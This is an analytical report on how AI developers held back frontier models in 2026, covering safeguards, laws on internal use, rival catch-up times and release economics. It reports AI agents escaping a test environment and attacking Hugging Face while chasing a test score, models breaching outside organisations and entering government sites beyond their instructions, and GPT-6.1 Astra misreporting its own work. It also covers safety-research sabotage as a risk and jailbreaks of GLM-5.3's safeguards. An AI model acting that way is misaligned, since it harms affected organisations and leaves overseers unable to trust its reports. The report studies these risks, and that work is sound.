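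Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its older models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals even after very large numbers of people had used them. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from the previous model was larger than usual. If a company kept several generations of models to itself, the gap between its latest widely used model and the one it was using internally would grow with each one, and the public record would be weaker evidence about the newer model.

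Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach its policy's threshold for AI research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

All of this is Anthropic's assessment of itself. The public version of the risk update omits some passages, which Anthropic made available to its technical staff and promised to some outside reviewers. Three days after publication, Anthropic also issued a correction clarifying that its adversarial testing of its training monitor had covered one key component, not the full system. Still, Anthropic probably wanted to do more than reassure people, since it published a list of its own errors.

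### The incidents of 2026

Most of the damage that outsiders can confirm came from tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists five hacking incidents or attempts that became known between July and September.

| Developer | Made public | Who was affected | Was the model unreleased? | What the model was doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face | Yes, according to *TIME* | Undergoing a test of hacking skill |
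| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations it did not name | One was internal; the status of the others at the time is unclear | Undergoing tests |
| Meta | 5 August | Another company | Unclear | Undergoing a security test run by the firm Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Unclear | Undergoing a test of hacking skill |
| Unknown, possibly OpenAI | 28 September | A Canadian government website (attempts only) | Unknown | Unknown |

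In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and got into its data-processing systems. KTVU loosely attributes the attack to "ChatGPT", OpenAI's consumer product, but the *TIME* article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes an unreleased model that escaped its test environment. The model was probably not GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI treats the incident and its early evidence about Astra as separate developments.

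METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. If so, they were pursuing a high score without regard for who owned the systems they entered, rather than scheming as in the loss-of-control scenario.

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its own models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April and Mythos 5 went to partners in June, so at least some of the tests may have taken place before the models had any outside users.

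Holding back the public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, or any other attack by a model that had no customers yet. The cases also weaken the argument for waiting to build safeguards until a model has been measured, because measuring it requires tests like these, and here the tests themselves caused the harm. A secure test environment and working monitoring therefore have to be ready before the first dangerous test, though the cases don't show that every safeguard has to be ready before training. Both are much quicker to build than protection against a state's hackers.

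### What the incidents can't show about frequency

Anthropic's figures of three affected organisations and 141,000 runs don't show how often a model breaks into outside systems during testing. Dividing them gives about one break-in per 47,000 runs, but several runs may have affected the same organisation, and most runs may have had no way of reaching an outside system. Anthropic's total doesn't separate the runs that could reach one from those that couldn't. If only 1,000 could, the rate among those would be at least three in 1,000.

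The rate in ordinary internal use could be much lower or higher. These tests asked models to hack, which gave them more reason to attack something than normal coding work does. But models in ordinary use have access to real company systems and work for far longer in total. Estimating how often they do harm would require the number of tasks they carry out and the number of serious incidents monitoring detects, and companies rarely publish either.

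The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look for them and how willing they are to disclose them. Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's. Google's incidents happened in May, but according to KTVU the company disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Other developers may have similar cases that no journalist has asked about, or they may have run safer tests.

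Four of the largest developers had such incidents within a few months, so the problem isn't confined to one careless company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying in August that, as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow."

### Restricting who can use a new model internally

Developers have since begun to limit internal use as well as release. Anthropic, for example, delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei did not name the model, give dates or say which staff could use it and for what.

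This goes further than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, after which the model was available across the company. A staged rollout lets monitoring teams watch a small number of uses closely before they have to watch thousands, but the company's engineers have to work with an older model for a time. Outsiders don't know how long the restriction lasted or how many people it covered, so they can't tell whether it reduced the risk much.

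Stix and colleagues had proposed more formal controls in 2025. Each company would set written rules on who may use its most advanced models and under what conditions. One team would supervise internal use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. The company would also test models for scheming before staff use them, and give selected officials a system card before internal deployment begins. For Mythos Preview, those officials would have received a system card before 24 February. Anthropic published one on 7 April, which was prompt by the standards of public release but six weeks after the internal risk began.

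### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable. He wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* explains that the aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one and progress becomes too fast for people to control. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

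A 14-day wait matters more as research gets faster. If a company needs four months to produce each new model generation, the wait adds at most about 12 percent to the cycle, and probably less, because staff can continue the research with the previous model. If AI cuts the cycle to two weeks, the same wait could double it.

A wait also limits how many generations of models a company can develop in a year. If each generation needs help from the one before and training takes no time, the maximum is 26 with a 14-day wait, about six with a 60-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. Nobody could oversee 26 generations in a year, so Anthropic's 14-day wait prevents only the most extreme runaway progress. The proposed law would hold progress closer to the pace at which companies released new models in 2026.

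Tech Trenches points out that the 14-day rule has a large exemption for work on alignment, security and safety, which can begin immediately. A good argument for the exemption is that it gives safety researchers two weeks with the best available model before anyone uses it to push capabilities further. But the line between safety and capabilities work is blurred, and Anthropic decides where it falls. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant.

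The exemption creates another problem if the new model can't be trusted. The first two of Anthropic's six dangers were that a model might do safety research badly or deliberately undermine it, yet the 14-day rule lets a new model do safety research on its first day. The wait therefore limits how fast models can improve one another, but it offers little protection against the sabotage that worried Anthropic in April. A better rule against sabotage would start new models on work where mistakes are easy to notice, whatever the work is for.

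It is also unclear when the two weeks begin. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, counts the 14 days from the end of training. But staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and developers routinely take snapshots of a model while training continues. If the rule covered only finished models, a company could use a nearly finished one for capabilities research before the two weeks began. Anthropic may intend the rule to cover unfinished models too, and a law would certainly have to.

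Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's wait before release to the written rules that its author gives his own coding agents, one of which twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can discipline staff and block a model's access in software. It is still useful because it points to the main weakness, which is that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has done so without access to its records.

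The most promising check is embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. Johnson lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture among those Anthropic has brought in and given what it calls "employee-like access". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that AI companies have not fully kept the promise of such access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

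Evaluators can learn a good deal from even partial access. KTVU reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. With that kind of access, evaluators could search usage records for capabilities work done while a model is held back, but they would find it harder to judge whether a project labelled as safety research really was safety research.

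### Which laws reach internal use

Most of these limits are voluntary, and the law covers internal use unevenly. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to include more than public or commercial release, and that some texts explicitly included internal use. Kwon and Casper are less optimistic, mainly because they also consider whether the authorities could find out what developers are doing. Their comparison covers the rules as of January 2026.

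| Rules | What reaches internal use | What starts at release, or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of internal use and its risks; yearly review of the company's safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for some whistleblowers | No register of the developers covered; no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries and yearly review; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | No whistleblower protection; applies only to New York; no independent verification |
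| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Systems that a company puts into service for its own use; a general safety framework; reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | A detailed report on the model is due only when it goes on the market |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Officials could request code, data and weights | Enforcement applies only to models released outside the company |

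The two state laws are the most explicit about internal use. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the faster deadline for reporting incidents, while California's law protects employees who speak up. That protection may be more useful than the faster deadline, since much of what the public learned in November about unreleased models came from employees. Both laws leave important terms undefined, including "extensively", which helps determine when internal use counts.

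Quarterly summaries can also arrive after a model's purely internal period is over. In 2026, Mythos Preview went from first internal use to limited release in six weeks. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require an update between summaries. The summaries are confidential and don't include the underlying test data, so officials must largely trust the company's account.

European law covers internal use in principle but requires less detail about it. A company has to write a full report on a general-purpose model when it puts the model on the market. Before that, the main document is the company's general safety framework, which needn't describe the model that staff are using. The law also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, and it clearly wouldn't cover a model that also writes production code. A developer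 might still try to claim it for a model used only to research its successors, the use that most worries Stix and colleagues.

The proposed federal law has the widest gap. Officials could demand a company's code and weights, but they would have no reason to ask for those of a model that never leaves the company, and even if they did ask, they could not enforce the rules against it. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note.

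None of the enacted rules in this comparison requires a company to get approval before its staff start using a new model. The law Amodei wants would come closer, because its risk assessments would cover internal use. According to InfoCom, it would also require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and would let the authorities block a model's training or use if its abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

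## How long safeguards take, and how soon others have the same capability

Holding back a model keeps a dangerous ability from criminals only until another developer offers the same ability with weaker protection, so how long it works depends on the developer's competitors.

### A timing test

Holding back a model serves its purpose only if the safeguard work left when training ends takes less time than rivals need to offer the same capability with weaker safeguards. This test is a simplification made for this report and doesn't come from any developer's policy.

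Suppose a safeguard takes *S* months to build, the developer does *b* months of that work before training ends, and a rival's model arrives *R* months after training ends. The developer then has to hold the model back for *S* − *b* months, and the hold succeeds if *S* − *b* is less than *R*.

Each month of safeguard work done before training ends shortens the necessary hold by a month. For example, a misuse classifier might take five months to build when a rival is four months from having the same capability. A developer that starts building it when training ends will finish a month after the rival catches up. If the developer has already done two months of the work, it needs to hold the model for only three months and will finish a month before the rival catches up.

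The test covers only misuse by outsiders. Theft or an internal accident can happen on any day of the hold, so the hold can be dangerous even if the developer passes the test. The test also assumes that the developer knows during training which safeguard the model will need. If a dangerous ability comes as a surprise, *b* may be close to zero.

The words "with weaker safeguards" matter too, because a rival that releases an equally capable model with strong safeguards gives criminals little they didn't already have.

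### What developers built while they waited

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 105 days after its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, which it had kept from the public. Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, and its main addition was a set of blocks on dangerous subjects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* describes classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists distillation and building advanced AI as blocked subjects.

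Fable 5 can pass higher-risk questions to a weaker model to answer instead of refusing them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). VKTR identifies the weaker model as Claude Opus 4.8 and reports that under 5 percent of sessions trigger the safeguards.

Anthropic had started work on its biology and chemistry safeguards well before the 105-day hold. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, it already considered its protections good enough to keep the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons very low. Most of the new work was probably on cybersecurity. Anthropic was also preparing a new model during the hold, so the classifiers may have been ready before the model was.

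Anthropic also saved time by launching with safeguards that were too broad. It said in June that it was being cautious at first and would refine them later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With the models it released on 1 September, it expected the safeguards to intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 percent less often per session on cybersecurity.

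These figures count interventions, not harmful requests caught, so they don't show whether the classifiers had become more accurate or just more lenient. They do show that a developer can end a hold before its classifiers are precise, if customers will put up with unnecessary blocks for a few months. But the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

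OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for a much shorter time, 27 days. That is probably too little time to build a full set of misuse protections from nothing, but OpenAI had been preparing safeguards since at least December 2025. The most visible restriction at launch was the limit on advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI has not published a schedule showing which safeguards it finished during the 27 days, so outsiders can't calculate *b* for Astra.

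Both companies shortened the wait by releasing their models while still holding back the dangerous ability. Anthropic still gives Mythos 5, the version with fewer blocks, only to selected partners. Recognising and blocking hacking requests is much less work than finding a safe way to let everyone make them. The drawback is that the classifier has to work, because the model the public now uses still has the ability.

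Johnson reported that by November 2026, Anthropic's classifiers were no longer good enough for the models it wanted to release next. The classifiers had been protecting Fable models for almost six months, and Anthropic had refined them at least once. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months, so the company apparently still thought the classifiers were adequate for those.

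Work on safeguards can therefore go out of date. A more capable model gives a successful attacker more help, so the developer can tolerate fewer classifier errors, and *S* grows with each generation. A developer that planned for the classifier its current model needs may have done less of the work for the next model than it thought.

Amodei didn't explain what was wrong with the classifiers. They may have missed too many harmful requests, which would have left Anthropic little choice but to wait. Or they may have blocked so many harmless requests that the new models would have been frustrating to use. In that case, Anthropic could have released the models sooner with broad blocks, as it did in June, but decided not to.

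### When the fault is in the model

The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved when users asked for ordinary things. Its persistence and its unauthorised behaviour are closely related, because a model that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are restrictions it should respect. According to Japan Today, OpenAI disclosed the week before the hold began that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by entering government websites without permission.

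The model reported its own work poorly, which made unauthorised actions harder to catch. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder and hears that it did so has no reason to check whether it also opened an email account.

A misuse classifier does little about such faults, because the user's request is harmless. Monitoring can stop some unauthorised actions, but it doesn't make the model's reports honest. The developer has to change the training, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 instead of making minor repairs. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later. That is at best a rough guide to how long such a fault takes to fix, since OpenAI may have begun work on the successor before the cancellation.

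The timing test doesn't apply to a hold of this kind, because the harm comes from the faulty model itself and not from criminals who could switch to a competitor's model. If a competitor had released an equally capable model in October, GPT-6.1 Astra would have been just as likely to exceed its instructions, and OpenAI's customers would still have been better off without it.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

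GPT-2, in 2019, is the earliest example of outsiders catching up during a hold. That June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own copy of the full-size model. He planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a copy they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This was about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked, which gave outsiders a plan to follow. The hold failed to keep the capability from others until OpenAI's release, but this had little consequence because the model turned out to be harmless.

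Open-weight models are now the usual standard of comparison, because their developers can't enforce safeguards after publication. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and checks how long ago closed models reached the score of the best open-weight ones. From January to May 2026, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier.

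The lag of open-weight models hasn't steadily grown or shrunk. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at about three months in October 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used another general index and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

These lags measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it, so they can be misleading as a forecast of when an open model will match the best closed model. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Fable 5, released the same month, scored 60. Open-weight developers may take longer than four months to match an unusually large jump at the frontier.

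The choice of benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, so a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. But the post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service can make a model look worse than it is.

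A general score is weak evidence of hacking ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published direct measurements of that ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does from its compiled code. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

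AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company's network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Together the tests give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI lists several limits to its estimate of the lag. It made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it may slightly overstate the lag. It had few simulated networks, and treats those results as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It measured only cyber ability, so the estimate does not cover biology. The comparison also leaves out the biggest jump in 2026, because GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February, which predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest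 closed American models.

An equally capable open-weight model can also be cheaper. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, so they may not need the best model.

### GLM-5.3 and the level of Mythos Preview

Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, was the first open-weight model with a serious claim to match Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that the model could build complete attacks on software by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against the protected versions of Claude.

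*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the closest comparison between the two models. On ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference too small to mean much.

If the two models are equally capable, the lag was about four to five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is further behind on other measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index for cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, when no one outside Anthropic had yet used Mythos Preview.

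The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The differences probably come from what each test covers. ExploitBench focuses on one difficult skill in one browser component, while Epoch's index combines several kinds of hacking, so a model can match another at that skill and still trail it in other kinds of hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight competitors, so Epoch's figure deserves some weight, but a developer planning for safety should use the shorter estimate.

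Memorisation may distort all of these results. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training helped it see what had changed. Memorised code is less help to an attacker looking for an unknown flaw. But Irregular found the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may affect the absolute scores more than the lag.

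According to Mathur, Amodei wrote in the November essay that the gap between American and Chinese models was generally six to 12 months, and that the gap between leading American companies was only a few months.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

A competitor in the same country can end a developer's lead long before an open-weight model does. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April 2026, 16 days after the limited release of Mythos Preview began. AISI tested both models on a simulated network attack that has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

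| Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps | Who could get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Anthropic's partners, from 7 April |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | OpenAI's customers, from 23 April |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Anyone, with the weights due by 27 July |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10 and concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10, the same as the original Mythos Preview result. It put the newer version of Mythos Preview at 6 of 10.

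Ten runs are too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. A model with a 30 percent success rate would have about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at most once in ten runs. It would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding six or more times, so the newer Mythos Preview was probably better than the older one.

These tests don't show whether a criminal could have used GPT-5.5 in the same way, because AISI doesn't say whether the version it tested had the public version's safeguards. A later report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that it did not. For that report, the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested closed American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, to measure everything the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. However, the report doesn't mention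 GPT-5.5, and it describes tests from July, not April.

So OpenAI had roughly the same capability as Anthropic within weeks, but it is unclear whether OpenAI offered that capability to the public with weaker safeguards. If it did, Anthropic's deadline was 23 April, 58 days after staff began using Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 came out 47 days after that date. If GPT-5.5's protections were good enough to stop most attackers, the deadline was the release of the first capable open-weight model.

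Kimi K3 could have been that model. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks, and in one run it finished an attack that no model had finished before Mythos Preview. On average, though, it reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. It also didn't gain full control of the target, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 is a better candidate, but it came out in August, about two months after Fable 5's safeguards came into use.

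The tests simplify real attacks in the same ways for every model. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds could probably attack a small, badly protected company, but the tests don't show that it could get into a bank.

### Working the test with these numbers

The table below shows how much work on a safeguard a developer has to finish before training ends, for three different deadlines. The two-month column corresponds to the 58 days before GPT-5.5, if that model's safeguards were the weaker ones. The other two columns use the low and high ends of AISI's range for open-weight models, and the low end is also Epoch's general figure.

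| Total work on the safeguard | Rival after 2 months | Rival after 4 months | Rival after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None, but no margin | None | None |
| 4 months | 2 months | None, but no margin | None |
| 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months |

A developer should aim to do more than these minimums, because one that only meets them will finish on the day the rival's model arrives.

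Waiting is easiest to justify when a safeguard takes two months to build, which might be a new restriction on who can use the model for certain work or a change to existing classifiers. GPT-6 Astra's 27 days were well within even the shortest deadline, but OpenAI had done much of the work earlier. A developer that can finish within two months of the end of training gains little by starting sooner, unless it has a very close competitor.

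If safeguards take four months to build, whether they are ready before a rival has the same capability depends on how far behind the rival is. Fable 5 roughly fits this case, since Anthropic finished the work three and a half months after it first used Mythos Preview internally. That would have been about two weeks before a rival four months behind caught up, or about six weeks after a rival two months behind did. Nobody at Anthropic could have known in February which of these would happen.

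Doing safeguard work before training ends can improve a developer's chance of finishing it before a rival has the same capability. Suppose the rival is equally likely to reach that capability at any time between four and seven months after training ends. A developer with five months of safeguard work left when training ends has a two-in-three chance of finishing first. If it does one more month of that work in advance, it is certain to finish first. If the five months of work take six, its chance falls to one in three.

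If a safeguard takes a year to build, waiting can't realistically replace preparation. Even with the seven-month deadline, the developer has to start five months before training ends. The longest 2026 hold of known length was three and a half months, so a developer willing to wait that long would need to do eight and a half months of the work in advance, whatever its rivals did. Security that can stop a capable state takes even longer to build.

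After a long hold, the new safeguards also protect a model that is out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a safeguard took 12 months to build, the best models would by then handle tasks nearly six times as long as the held model could. The developer would probably want to release a successor by that point, and it would need better protection.

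The developer has slightly more time than the table's lag figures show, for two reasons. First, researchers measure the lag from a closed model's release, not from the end of its training. If a developer normally takes six weeks to release a finished model, a four-month lag gives it about five and a half months. Second, competitors can learn from a public model's answers, so keeping the model private may slow them down. However, an open-weight developer may be further along than its last release suggests, since it has unreleased models too.

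### Whether a short hold helps defenders anyway

Supporters of waiting can reply that a hold is useful even if rivals catch up before the safeguards are finished, because an attacker who gets a capable model in August can't use a flaw that a company repaired in April. Fasano and colleagues defend Anthropic's limited release as a head start before malicious people had similar models. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

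This reply shows that the timing test is too strict for judging holds as a whole, because a developer can miss its deadline for safeguards and still have reduced the harm that follows. But the reply supports only a hold in which defenders can use the model, as partners did in Project Glasswing.

The defenders' head start can also outlast the hold, because attackers can't use a released model for hacking if its safeguards work. For Mythos Preview, the head start over open-weight models lasted from April until about August, past the release of Fable 5 in June. That is at least as long as the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, though many volunteer projects needed more time. Anthropic found that simple attacks failed against protected Claude models, which supports this reading, but the company was testing its own product, and determined attackers use more than simple techniques.

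Defenders lose their head start if the developer releases the model to the public without working safeguards, because attackers then get the same help from it. Defenders therefore benefit from early work on safeguards, even though they have no use for the safeguards themselves.

A fix also protects people only once it reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the time between when a fix is published and when users receive it, which they call the patch gap. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before it releases the updated browser, so anyone can compare the old and new code to find out what was wrong.

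Ament and colleagues gave published security repairs to GLM-5.3, which used them to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, each costing about $1,000 in computing. A user could have lost passwords and files just by visiting a malicious page. Before August, an attacker needed a skilled engineer or a restricted model to do this quickly. Now every published repair can help attackers target users who are still waiting for the update.

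Because of the patch gap, it matters whether a repair reached users before GLM-5.3 came out. Repairs that did were safe from this kind of attack, but one that a maintainer wrote in September had to reach users faster than an attacker could read it. A hold that produces thousands of reports but few delivered updates may leave defenders with many flaws to fix just when fixing them becomes riskier. Leaving the flaws alone would still be worse, since the model can find some without help.

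Capable open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this an exaggeration, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods within a week.

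The critic is probably right about hospitals, and Delangue is probably right about technology companies with their own security engineers. A few months of early access are enough for an organisation that can fix its own software and release the update itself. A hospital has to wait for its suppliers, then find a time to install the update without interrupting care. Such organisations may spend most of the four extra months waiting, and the safeguards on the models attackers can use matter more to them than the head start.

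## Whether developers keep models back when it costs them money

A developer may release a model before finishing its safeguards, even if it has time to finish them before competitors catch up. It starts losing sales and part of its lead as soon as it holds the model back, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay it anything.

### What a hold costs, and who benefits

AI companies depend heavily on revenue from new models. Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of its latest quarterly revenue from models less than six months old, according to its stock market prospectus, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the same share applied, new models earned about $4.5 billion a month. Holding back one model wouldn't lose all of that,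 because customers could keep using the previous one. But if a tenth of those sales went to competitors, the hold would cost about $450 million a month.

Holding a model back would hardly reduce a developer's expenses. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business does. It could use the spare computers for research, though that would widen the gap between internal and public models that worries the AI Futures Project. Anthropic can afford to wait, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but a smaller developer might not survive a long hold.

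Most of the harm that a hold prevents would have fallen on people other than the developer, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack. Economists call such harm an externality. Suppose a hold costs the developer *C* in lost profit and lowers the expected harm to everyone by *B*. The developer would bear only a fraction *s* of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it gains from the hold only if *sB* is greater than *C*. Society gains whenever *B* is greater than *C*, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. If *C* is $1 billion, *B* is $5 billion and *s* is 10 percent, the hold prevents five times as much harm as it costs, but the developer ends up $500 million worse off.

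Liability law can raise *s*, which would have to reach 20 percent in this example for the developer to break even. In his November essay, Amodei described a second way good conduct can benefit a developer, which he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says this makes those companies more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Caution can also drive customers away. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

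### A model of two competing developers

Economists study races like this with preemption games, in which each player chooses when to act and gets a reward for acting first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies one to AI. The paper is a preprint marked as preliminary and has not been peer reviewed.

Two identical developers start work at the same moment, and each chooses one release date. A model gets better the longer its developer works on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first developer to release gets a share *α* of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally. A developer that releases at time *t* earns:

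e^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × its market share

Here *q*(*t*) is the model's quality at time *t*, *v* is the value of that quality to customers, and *r* is the rate at which later income loses value. The harm to the public, which falls as quality rises, doesn't appear in the formula because the developers don't pay for it.

A developer with no competitor keeps working on its model as long as the model's value grows faster than *r*. But if two competing developers plan to release on the same day, either can release slightly earlier and increase its share from half to *α* while giving up almost no quality. The other can respond by releasing earlier still. This stops only when the date is so early, and the model so poor, that a developer would do just as well to let the other go first and release a better model later.

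Qi gives a sample formula for quality, 1 − e^(−*γt*), but no numbers. The table uses illustrative values of 10 percent a year for *r* and 1 for *γ*, so a model reaches 63 percent of its maximum quality after a year.

| First developer's share of the market | First release | Quality at release, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (no advantage) | 29 months | 91 percent |
| 60 percent | 8.6 months | 51 percent |
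| 75 percent | 3.4 months | 25 percent |

Even a modest reward for being first brings the release forward by 20 months. Ignoring the public's safety has a much smaller effect with these settings. If the harm from a worthless model were as large as the value of a perfect one, the best release date for society would be about 32 months, only three months later than a developer with no competitor would choose. The early release is therefore due mainly to the first-mover reward, which would shrink if customers switched easily to whichever model was best.

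The paper wrongly concludes that both developers release on the early date. Each would then get only half the market. With a 60 percent first-mover share, either one would earn about 20 percent more by waiting until month 29 and accepting the smaller share. A more consistent outcome is that one developer releases early and the other much later. The public still gets a poor model early, but from one company instead of two.

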